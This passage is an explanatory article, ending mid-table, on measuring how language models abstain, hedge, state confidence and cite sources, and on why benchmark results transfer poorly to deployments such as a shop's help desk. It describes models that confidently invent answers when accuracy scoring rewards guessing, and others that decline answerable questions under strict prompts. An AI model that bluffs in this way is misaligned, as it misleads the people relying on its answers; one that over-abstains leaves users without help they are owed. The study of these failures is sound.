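# Evaluating whether AI systems abstain, express uncertainty and cite sources reliably where they are deployed

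## Three behaviours and what it means for a test result to transfer

People now ask large language models questions through chatbots, search engines and company help desks. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Three behaviours can help a reader tell them apart. A system can abstain, declining to give a definite answer because it lacks the knowledge or because nobody could answer the question as it stands. It can also express uncertainty, or cite a source for the reader to check. Researchers mostly measure these behaviours with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. A company that wants to use a model has to judge how well the benchmark score will hold in its own product.

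Suppose someone asks a model, "Can I return headphones I have already opened?" In a test prompt containing only that question, the model can't find out which shop sold them. A good reply abstains and asks for the shop's name, while a poor one states a thirty-day rule that many shops happen to have. Neither has a source to cite. Now suppose a shop puts the same model behind its help page, gives it a search tool over the shop's policies and instructs it to keep replies short and friendly. The search finds the returns page, so the model should answer, and it can include a link. To keep the reply short, it may also leave out a "probably", even if the returns page is two years old and the "probably" is warranted. The model is the same in both settings, but all three behaviours have changed, and so has whether it should abstain.

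*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) recorded a real switch of this kind with questions about the video game Minecraft. Llama 3.3 70B, working from memory, answered that copper horse armor gives 8 armor points, but the correct figure is 4. The game's wiki has covered that item only since July 2025. The same model abstained when it was given retrieval, which means looking up passages in a document collection and adding them to the prompt. The collection was an older copy of the wiki that did not include the item. Across 27 models, some of them run in two modes, the average share of unanswerable questions on which a model acknowledged that it lacked the answer rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with it. The share fell to 46.4% when the models could request further rounds of retrieval, so the result also depends on how search is set up.

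### Where abstaining ends and hedging begins

*Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats abstention as a matter of degree. The score r(x, y) measures how far a system abstains on a question x when its candidate reply is y. A score of 1 is full abstention, 0 is a plain answer, and anything between is partial abstention, such as a reply that says the system doesn't know and then offers a guess. The score depends on how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its reply, and how well the question and reply accord with human values. If any of these three quantities is 0, the system abstains fully, and if all three are 1, it answers. For everything in between, the designer picks a rule that combines them.

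A test needs a cutoff on that scale for what counts as abstaining, and researchers put it in different places. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets with unanswerable questions, accept any reply that refrains from answering directly, including one that expresses uncertainty or adds caveats. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) counts a balanced statement of two opposing views as abstention. Thakur and his co-authors are stricter, and count it as a failure when a model with no means of checking says that copper horse armor does not exist. When they rescored their data under a lenient rule that accepts such denials, their findings about retrieval held, but those about release date and about "thinking" (letting the model write out reasoning before it answers) changed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) covers agents, which are systems that carry out actions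 as well as write, and gives no credit to an agent that hedges in words while performing the critical action. That seems right, because hedging does not undo an action such as deleting an account.

AI systems express uncertainty in two ways. Stated confidence is a probability or rating that the system gives for its answer. A hedge is wording such as "probably" or "I am not sure" without a number. Hedging can overlap with partial abstention, and a workable test is whether the reply still commits to an answer. "Probably fourteen days" is a hedged answer, while "that depends on the shop" is an abstention.

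Citing means attaching a pointer, usually a link, to a claim. The pointer can fail, for instance, because the source does not exist or does not support the claim. Citing depends more directly on the available tools than the other two behaviours do. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) sent 401 test prompts to ChatGPT with web search on and off, and got no citations with search off.

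### Refusals, and the causes of abstention

A system may say "I can't help with that" because it lacks an answer or because its developer forbids one. *RefusalBench* (2025) calls the first epistemic refusal and the second compliance refusal. Wen and colleagues count both as abstention, since their scheme includes a human-values term. It is better to test them separately, because an assistant's refusal to give bomb-making instructions doesn't show whether it will admit that the returns policy leaves a question unanswered. Studies of models' internal activity also support the separation. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that the two kinds share a common core, but that features specific to each emerge sharply in the final layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds only partial overlap across ambiguous questions,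 missing knowledge and human values.

The literature uses terms such as "abstention" inconsistently. Encarnación and colleagues, for example, report an "abstention rate" that counts only replies declining the task outright, which is closer to refusal.

Abstention in the narrower sense still has several causes, and they call for different replies:

- Missing knowledge: the answer exists, but neither the model's training nor its documents contain it. The system should acknowledge the gap and, if it can, point to someone who has the answer.
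- An unanswerable question, such as who won the football World Cup of 2030. No further detail would help.
- A false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay. The useful reply corrects the premise.
- Missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription of 5 mg per kg and who asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The useful reply asks for the weight.
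- Outdated information: the model once had the right answer and the world has moved on. This is perhaps the hardest to notice from the inside, because nothing seems to be missing.

Kirichenko and colleagues add questions that turn on personal opinion, and they separate missing context from unclear intent.

A single abstention score averages over these causes, even though a change of setting can affect them in opposite ways. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on answerable questions and on unanswerable ones with unknown answers, false premises or missing context. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%, the reverse of the Minecraft result. The most likely explanation is that the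 questions differed. If a model finds a page that lists leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, it can see that copper is missing. But no page can show whether a user who asks for the capital of Georgia means the country or the state, and the search results give the model more material to answer from. This explanation is still a conjecture, because the two studies also used different models, retrieval systems and graders.

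### Four measures, worked on ten questions

Suppose the shop's assistant receives ten questions and states a probability of being right with each answer it gives.

| Question | Response | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer | 90% | correct |
| 2 | answer | 90% | correct |
| 3 | answer | 90% | correct |
| 4 | answer | 90% | correct |
| 5 | answer | 50% | correct |
| 6 | answer | 50% | correct |
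| 7 | answer | 50% | wrong |
| 8 | answer | 50% | wrong |
| 9 | abstention | none | none |
| 10 | abstention | none | none |

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Raising one tends to lower the other. If the assistant abstained whenever its confidence fell below 80%, only the first four answers would remain, so coverage would fall to 40% and selective accuracy would rise to 100%. The best cut-off depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with an abstention. Neither number shows whether an abstention was appropriate. If the policy pages do settle question 10, the abstention left a customer without an answer that the shop had on file.

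Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the answers turn out correct. In the table, two of the four answers with a stated probability of 50% were correct, which is an exact match. All four answers with a stated probability of 90% were correct, which is as close to 90% as four answers can get. These results are consistent with good calibration, but eight answers are far too few to establish it in practice.

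Discrimination is how well the confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Pairing each of the 6 correct answers with each of the 2 wrong ones gives 12 pairs. In 8 of them the correct answer has the higher confidence, and the other 4 are ties, which count half. The score is (8 + 2) / 12, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5. This score is called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve".

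A system can have either property without the other. If the assistant had stated 75% for all eight answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated, because 6 of the 8 were correct. But its discrimination would have been 0.5, so its scores wouldn't have helped anyone decide which answers to double-check. If it had stated 60% where it said 90%, and 20% where it said 50%, its discrimination would have stayed at 0.83 but its calibration would have been much worse. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because relabelling the scores is enough.

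All four numbers describe a system together with a set of questions. Suppose four more customers ask about returns from abroad, which the policy pages don't cover, and the assistant answers all four with 90% confidence and gets them all wrong. The answers it gives with 90% confidence are now right half the time, even though the model hasn't changed.

### What surrounds a model in use

A deployment setting is everything around a model in use: its users and their questions, the instructions, the tools and documents, the interface, and the consequences of a mistake. A test can differ from it in any of these, as well as in the length of the conversation and the grader.

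A change in users is hard to separate from a change in questions, because ordinary people do not know which facts matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, a 2026 paper on people who go to court without a lawyer, cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which, 41.1% of the time, models assumed values for missing facts without saying so and then answered. A legal test that supplies every relevant fact cannot detect this behaviour. Instructions also affect whether models answer. When Thakur and his co-authors used a prompt from RefusalBench that tells models to answer only from the supplied documents, the models declined many questions that they could have answered.

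Most benchmarks ask a single question. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) instead varied the turn that came before the question. Abstention by the model Gemma fell by 31.9 percentage points when an earlier assistant turn had confidently stated an answer and the evidence was neutral. Abstention by another model, gpt-oss, rose by 41.3 points when a user insisted on a claim, though the user's message also asked for confirmation, which may explain part of the rise. Long conversations create a deeper problem because, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out, what users type next can depend on the model's replies, the interface and the workflow. A sample of questions collected beforehand may therefore not resemble the ones users ask in the product.

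A model's test results can change with the interface used to reach it. Most tests use an API, the connection that lets other software send text to the model, while most people use a website or an app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts by both routes to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API on average, and adjusting the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. Providers rarely disclose exactly which model version their website runs, so some of the gap may come from different versions. The interface can also change the kinds of sources a system cites. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT's website drew mainly on editorial and review pages, whereas its API favoured manufacturers and brands.

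Stakes and graders differ between a test and deployment almost by definition. A wrong answer about a dog's dose can harm the dog in deployment, but not in a benchmark. Tests often rely on a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's replies. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The shop's customer instead finds out whether the answer was right when the refund arrives or doesn't.

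### A rate, a ranking, or the existence of a failure

Transfer is the degree to which a result measured in a test holds in a particular deployment setting, and the term is meaningless unless that setting is named. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, explain that a measurement together with assumptions implies an inference. The usual assumptions are that the test questions are independent of the model, that they are drawn independently from a single population, and that there are enough of them. Under these assumptions, a score estimates how the model would do on new questions from that population. Any broader conclusion needs further assumptions and evidence for them, and the number of assumptions depends on the claim.

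The most demanding claim is a rate in use, for example that the assistant will answer 5% of customers' questions wrongly. To support it, the test must match the mix of questions and everything else that affects the rate. Absolute scores can change even when a new test closely follows the old one. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, using the original procedure, and found that models did 11% to 14% worse on the new version.

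The order of the models stayed the same on that copy, which suggests that a test could still show that system A abstains more reliably than system B, even if the exact figures don't transfer. Rankings of language models are less stable than the ImageNet result implies. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt writes that rankings are no longer as stable on benchmarks that pool many tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six benchmarks for agents, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Wang and colleagues found that the order of systems can differ between the API and the website, even when the questions are the same. A gap of a few points on a leaderboard is therefore very weak evidence for a buyer choosing between two systems.

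The claim that a failure exists needs the least evidence, because one verified case proves that a system can invent a fact or act while voicing doubt. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, does not expect its rates to hold elsewhere, but it does expect its finding that a widely used evaluator can miss a serious type of failure to carry over. Finding no failures in a test is much weaker evidence that a system never fails. If 300 independent test questions turn up no failure, the true rate in that same population could still be about 1%, by the usual 95% standard, which would mean 100 failures a month at a help desk that handles 10,000 questions a month. A claim that a failure exists should also specify the setting. For example, Llama 3.3 70B invented an armor value when it worked from memory, but not when it answered the same question with retrieval.

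## Theory: when abstaining pays, and why scores depend on the setting

Whether the shop's assistant should answer a question depends on how likely the answer is to be right and on how much harm a wrong one would do. A scoring rule can put both into numbers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns on average

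p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p − L(1 − p) is above 0, which rearranges to

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving at L = 3, where it earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. At L = 9 the same answer loses 1 point on average, so the assistant should abstain.

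The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957), designing a machine to read printed characters, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to find the best policy. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which usually gets the credit, gave the optimal rejection rule and a general relation between error rate and rejection rate. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) use a modern version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. An error has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection c, and the system answers only if its top probability exceeds 1 − c. Setting c = 1/(1 + L) turns one version into the other. They also point out that the system doesn't need the exact probability, only whether it exceeds the threshold. With c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, so the system answers whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, although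 a reader who sees the stated confidence does need the exact number.

Scoring an abstention as 0 is a convention. If an abstention sends the customer into a phone queue and is worth −0.2, the threshold for answering at L = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If it includes the name of a colleague who knows the answer and is worth +0.2, the threshold rises to 0.6.

A more serious limitation is that p must be the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. For example, if the assistant tends to be overconfident about returns from abroad, the shop could set a higher confidence threshold for answering those questions.

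Some organisations would rather cap the rate of errors than set a penalty for each one. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a system that answers as many questions as it can while keeping the error rate among its answers below a target. When the mix of questions changes, a fixed penalty leaves the threshold for answering the same, but a cap can change it. Suppose the cap is 5%, and the system gets 96% of easier questions and 90% of harder ones right. If nine in ten questions are easier, the system can answer everything with a 4.6% error rate. If only half are, answering everything gives a 7% error rate, so the system has to abstain on four in five of the harder questions.

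### Why accuracy makes guessing the best policy

Many benchmarks report plain accuracy, the share of all questions that a system answers correctly. Wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, so L and the threshold are both 0. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that this holds whatever the system believes about the correct answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday that the model doesn't know. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring the point, while "I don't know" has no chance.

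The same article compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table give scores from the formula above, in points per 100 questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score at L = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score at L = 1 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. It gets 2 more answers right and 49 more wrong, so any penalty per error above 2/49, or about 0.04, puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. Selective accuracy, the share of given answers that are correct, is 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. Both models score below zero at L = 1, so a system that abstained on every question would beat them. But SimpleQA asks for obscure facts that a shop's customers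 would rarely ask about, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president.

Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini and got somewhat different figures. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. They then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's correct answers rose to 21.8% and its errors to 76.7%, while o4-mini's correct answers stayed about the same, at 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had initially got fewer answers right because it abstained more often, not because it knew less.

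Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten influential evaluations treat "I don't know". Only WildBench gives it any credit, and its grading instructions may still favour bluffing. Under those instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors or invented content gets 5 or 6. A method that makes a model abstain more will usually lower its headline score.

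Accuracy scores give developers an incentive to build models that guess, but developers can resist it. One model abstains on 52% of SimpleQA questions and another on 1%, though their developers faced the same leaderboards in the same industry. The mathematics shows that a buyer can't tell from an accuracy score whether a model abstains appropriately.

### The better system can change with the setting

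Penalising errors doesn't produce one correct ranking either. Suppose the shop is choosing between systems A and B, and has tested both on questions its documents answer and questions they don't.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 80% | 65% |
| Answerable: wrong | 15% | 5% |
| Answerable: abstains | 5% | 30% |
| Unanswerable: invents an answer | 60% | 15% |
| Unanswerable: abstains | 40% | 85% |

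Let u be the share of customers' questions that are unanswerable. Per 100 questions, the systems score

A: (1 − u)(80 − 15L) − 60Lu

B: (1 − u)(65 − 5L) − 15Lu.

At L = 1, A scores 65 − 125u and B scores 60 − 75u, so A is better only when fewer than 10% of questions are unanswerable. At L = 3, the scores are 35 − 215u and 50 − 95u, and B is better at every value of u. The same is true whenever L exceeds 1.5, because on answerable questions A gives 15 more correct answers per 100 than B but also makes 10 more errors.

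| Penalty | A, 5% unanswerable | B, 5% unanswerable | A, 20% unanswerable | B, 20% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 76 | 62 | 64 | 52 |
| L = 1 | 59 | 56 | 40 | 45 |
| L = 3 | 24 | 45 | −8 | 31 |

Every benchmark fixes u and L, whether or not its designers thought about them. A benchmark that has only answerable questions (u = 0) and reports accuracy (L = 0) puts A ahead of B by 15 points. One in which half the questions are unanswerable (u = 0.5) and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 (L = 1) puts B ahead by 20 points. Both results are correct, but neither applies to a help desk where 5% of questions are unanswerable and a wrong answer leads to an angry customer and a refund.

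Each system behaves the same way throughout that table, and only the questions and the penalty for an error change. In practice the percentages would change too, as they did when Xie and colleagues switched on search, so the example probably understates how much a ranking depends on the setting.

### Calibration belongs to a population

In the ten-question example, the assistant's calibration broke down when customers began to ask a new kind of question. It can also break down when only the mix of familiar questions changes. Suppose that, among the answers to which an assistant assigns an 80% probability, 95% are correct on domestic returns and 50% on returns from abroad. If the test set has two domestic questions for each foreign one, (95 + 95 + 50)/3 = 80% of these answers are correct, and the assistant looks perfectly calibrated. In a shop with two foreign questions for each domestic one,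 only (95 + 50 + 50)/3 = 65% would be correct.

With a penalty of 3, the assistant answers whenever its confidence exceeds 75%. These answers earn an average of 0.2 points each in the test mix but lose an average of 0.4 in the second shop, where abstaining would serve customers better. Even in the test mix, where calibration is perfect, the assistant could score higher. Each domestic answer earns 0.8 points and each foreign one loses 1, so abstaining on the foreign questions would raise the average from 0.2 to about 0.53. Overall calibration can't show this because it averages over the two groups.

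Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured a gap of this kind in an early question-answering model. When the model assigned a probability of 0.6 to an answer, the answer was right about 80% of the time on questions from its training dataset and 45% of the time on questions from elsewhere. On a test with roughly three familiar questions for every four unfamiliar ones, these answers would have been right 60% of the time, matching the model's stated probability.

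There is also a theoretical reason to expect error rates to depend on what people ask about. Kalai and colleagues analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They show that when a model has been trained only to predict text, its error rate on these facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appeared exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthday facts appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The theorem covers a stylised case and models that haven't yet gone through the later stages of training, which are meant to correct such errors.

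### Selective prediction when the questions change

In selective prediction, a system attaches a confidence to each answer and abstains when that confidence is too low. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines the two basic quantities, coverage and the error rate among answered cases, as averages over a single underlying distribution. It then studies an ideal case in which some rule from a known set fits the data perfectly. A system can then avoid errors by answering only when all the rules that fit the training examples agree. If the set is finite, the share of cases on which the system must abstain shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If the set is infinite, the system may have to abstain far more often. For straight-line boundaries between two classes, a system that never errs must abstain on every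 case under some distributions.

A change in the questions would not cause this ideal system to make errors, because the true rule is always among those it checks. The change would only reduce coverage. Nobody has such a list of candidate rules for a language model, so a change in the questions can raise the model's error rate without any drop in coverage that could serve as a warning.

Kamath and colleagues trained BERT, a small model by present standards, to answer questions about passages in the SQuAD dataset. They then tested it on mixtures of equal parts SQuAD and one of five other datasets, drawn from sources such as news and trivia. The model got 81% of SQuAD questions right and between 18% and 48% on the others. By abstaining when the model's own probability for its answer was low, a system could answer 48% of the mixture while keeping 80% of its answers correct. Training a second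 model to predict the first one's mistakes, partly on examples from an outside dataset not used in the test, raised that coverage to 56%. It would have been 75% if the confidence scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

Most of the difficulty came from mixing SQuAD questions with outside ones, and the second model made almost no difference on either kind alone. Uniform overconfidence doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, but when the two kinds are mixed, a wrong answer to a trivia question can rank above a correct answer about a SQuAD passage. Deployed products receive mixtures, so a team that tests familiar and unfamiliar questions separately could find that confidence separates right from wrong answers well in each set, yet still have a threshold that works poorly in deployment.

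Kamath and colleagues also tried to use a confidence threshold to spot questions that nobody could answer from the given passage. The best version scored 54.0%, while always making the majority choice scored 48.9%. The models are old, so the exact numbers matter little now, but a system's ability to abstain when it is likely to be wrong is still weak evidence that it can spot unanswerable questions.

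### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, offers a mathematical guarantee for any model, even a bad one. It starts from a set of calibration questions with known answers that the model wasn't trained on. Each correct answer gets a score, which is low if the model rates the answer as plausible. With 99 such questions and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the system outputs every candidate answer that scores at or below the cutoff, for instance "14 days" and "30 days".

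If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the output includes the correct answer. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) give the general result in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. With n calibration examples and a tolerated miss rate of α, the probability that the output includes the correct answer is at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Statisticians call this probability "coverage", but "inclusion rate" is clearer here because it avoids confusion with the share of questions a system answers.

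The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. A shop that calibrates in June and deploys in December violates this assumption, because the questions change when customers want to return gifts.

The guarantee also averages over all questions, including those the assistant doesn't answer, so with an inclusion rate of 90%, fewer than 90% of the answers customers see can be right. Suppose the assistant answers only when a single candidate remains, which happens on 20 questions in 100. All ten misses could be among those 20, making half of its answers wrong. Methods that directly limit the error rate among accepted answers avoid this problem, though they need a similar assumption about where the questions come from.

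The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the shop might have collected. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that with a large calibration set, a team's cutoff falls short of the target about half the time. A team can reduce this risk by aiming higher. With m calibration questions, aiming γ above the target leaves a probability of at most e^(−2mγ²) of falling short. For 1,000 questions and a 5% risk, γ is about 0.039, so a team that needs 90% should aim for about 94%.

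### What reweighting can repair

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses two groups to show why the guarantee fails when the questions change. Suppose scores tend to be low in the first group and high in the second. If the calibration set over-represents the first group, the cutoff will be too low for the population in use. Tibshirani and colleagues produced this effect with 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Their intervals, built for a 90% target, included the true value 90.2% of the time on data from the same source and 82.2% of the time after they changed the mix of inputs.

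They restored the rate to 90.8% by reweighting the calibration examples. Each example's weight is how common its kind of input is in use, divided by how common it is in the calibration set. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, which they estimate as (Σw)² / Σw². If the shop has 90 domestic and 10 foreign questions in its calibration set, but its customers ask equal numbers of each, then each domestic question gets a weight of 0.56 and each foreign one a weight of 5. The effective sample size falls from 100 to about 36.

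Reweighting is attractive before a launch because estimating the weights takes a sample of customers' questions but no correct answers. Estimating them well is hard, though. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) calibrated on medical questions with mostly factual responses and tested on questions whose responses were more prone to invention. Weights from a simple classifier moved the inclusion rates of most affected groups closer to target. However, the conditions were favourable because a factuality score defined the shift and the classifier received summaries of that type of score as input. A shop can't expect its records to contain the variable that distinguishes its customers' questions from the calibration questions.

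If the shift is mild, a team may not need weights. If no kind of question is more than ρ times as common in use as in calibration, the miss rate is at most ρ times its target α, so the inclusion rate is at least 1 − ρα. *COFT* (2026) estimated a ρ of 1.3 for prompts in a different style and 1.4 for prompts on different topics. With a target inclusion rate of 90%, these estimates give lower bounds of 87% and 86%, and the measured rates were 88% and 87%.

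The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In an example from Pournaderi, a group makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of the population in use, so ρ is about 21. For a 95% target, 1 − ρα is below zero, which makes the bound uninformative. Yet only 1% of the questions have changed, so overall inclusion can't fall much below 94%. Even so, the system could miss on every question from the small group with little change in the overall rate.

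Reweighting assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while the relation between a question and its answer stays the same. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, old calibration questions about the return period will have the wrong answers, and reweighting can't correct them. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of question that never occurs in the calibration set, because there are no examples to weight.

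A change in the model or its prompt also breaks the guarantee, even if the questions are identical. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied two routine settings between calibration and deployment: quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, and temperature, which controls the randomness of its output. Averaged over eight models, the inclusion rate was 0.902 when the settings matched, 0.639 when they didn't, and 0.508 for the worst mismatch. More cautious cutoffs restored the target in nearly all cases but produced larger sets of candidate answers, which are less useful to a reader.

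Changing the prompt can cause similar problems. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set an abstention threshold under a default prompt, with a risk budget of 0.10. The same threshold gave a risk of 0.078 under a formally worded prompt, but 0.203, about twice the budget, under a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Recalibrating with that prompt reduced the risk to 0.067. A developer who rewords a prompt can't tell in advance whether the risk will stay within the budget.

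Products that answer from retrieved documents have the same weakness. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that guarantees on the factuality of such answers often failed on all three datasets tested when the calibration data came from a different distribution than the test data. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes thresholds on held-out data, as conformal methods do, but explicitly claims no guarantee under distribution shift. Claiming no guarantee seems honest for a product whose questions and prompts keep changing.

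### Penalties that nobody states

Chow's rule requires a known penalty L, but a customer who asks about opened headphones doesn't state one. Kalai and colleagues observe that OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, but doesn't specify by how much. They propose the open rubric, a question that states how errors and abstentions will be scored, and they tried it on four frontier models. They concede that questions without a stated rubric are closer to real use, because users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

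An open rubric tests whether a model can follow a threshold it has been told, but in use the model has to infer the stakes from the question. Kalai and colleagues give examples of how much those stakes vary. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift, and overstating that limit is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. A model might respond correctly to every stated penalty and still guess the load limit as readily as the acronym. Kalai and colleagues also score every reply as correct, wrong or abstaining, which leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "probably 14 days".

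The shop has to measure what share of questions its documents leave unanswered, and how often answers stated with 80% confidence are right for its own customers, because neither can be derived from theory. The penalty for an error is partly a choice, and the example of systems A and B suggests settling it first. If the shop believes that 8% of questions are unanswerable when the true figure is 12%, it will pick A at L = 1 and lose 1 point per 100 questions. If it assumes a penalty of 1 when it should be 3, and 5% of questions are unanswerable, it will also pick A, but lose 21 points per 100.

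## Benchmarks: fixed question sets that score abstention

A benchmark for abstention needs questions that a good system would decline, plus answerable ones to expose a system that declines everything. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench mostly from existing datasets. They searched for papers on abstention and uncertainty in language models, shortlisted 82 datasets, and kept 17 in which abstaining was right for at least some questions. They made three more from well-known maths and science tests. The benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions in six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Each item has a prompt and a label for whether the model should abstain, and most of the datasets also include reference answers for the answerable questions.

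Benchmarks obtain unanswerable questions in different ways. Some questions contain a false premise, such as "When did George Orwell write 'The Adventures of Tom Sawyer'?" GSM8K-Abstain, which is based on a set of school maths problems, uses a script to delete everything before the final question and keeps both the full and the stripped version. For FreshQA, which covers current affairs, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions and labelled a question unanswerable if its correct answer had changed in between, because the tested models had all finished training on older data.

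### How a judge model codes a reply

There are too many ways to say "I don't know" for a simple text search to catch, so AbstentionBench uses a judge model, Llama 3.1 8B. The judge receives the question, the model's reply, any reference answers and the label, and returns "Yes" or "No". Its instructions describe what counts as abstention in each scenario, including asking for clarification, correcting the premise, or answering each reading of an ambiguous question separately. If the answer changes over time, an approximate answer with a note about the model's knowledge limits also counts.

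The main score is recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. Precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted, was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, so Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall.

To check the judge, three of the researchers labelled 300 replies by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. They used half of the replies to tune the judge's instructions and the other half to test it. The 88% agreement with human labels therefore rests on about 150 replies, which gives it a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. They also compared three possible judges:

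| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

The judges are about equally accurate but make different errors. For every 100 true abstentions in a sample like this one, Llama 3.1 8B would flag about 97 replies as abstentions, 83 correctly and 14 incorrectly. GPT-4o would flag about 80, 77 correctly and 3 incorrectly. Switching from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o could lower the measured abstention rate by about a sixth even if the replies stayed the same.

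The judge also receives the label for whether the model should have abstained. Its instructions warn that the label may be wrong, but a judge that relies on it anyway would be too generous on the questions that determine recall. The human check also used only replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to the general-knowledge datasets, so it covered none of the maths and science datasets and no reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The judge's accuracy is therefore least certain for the benchmark's best-known finding, which concerns reasoning models and maths.

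### Size, reasoning training and instructions

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, all from 2024 or early 2025. The table gives averages across the datasets for nine of them.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 80% | 66% |
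| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen 2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
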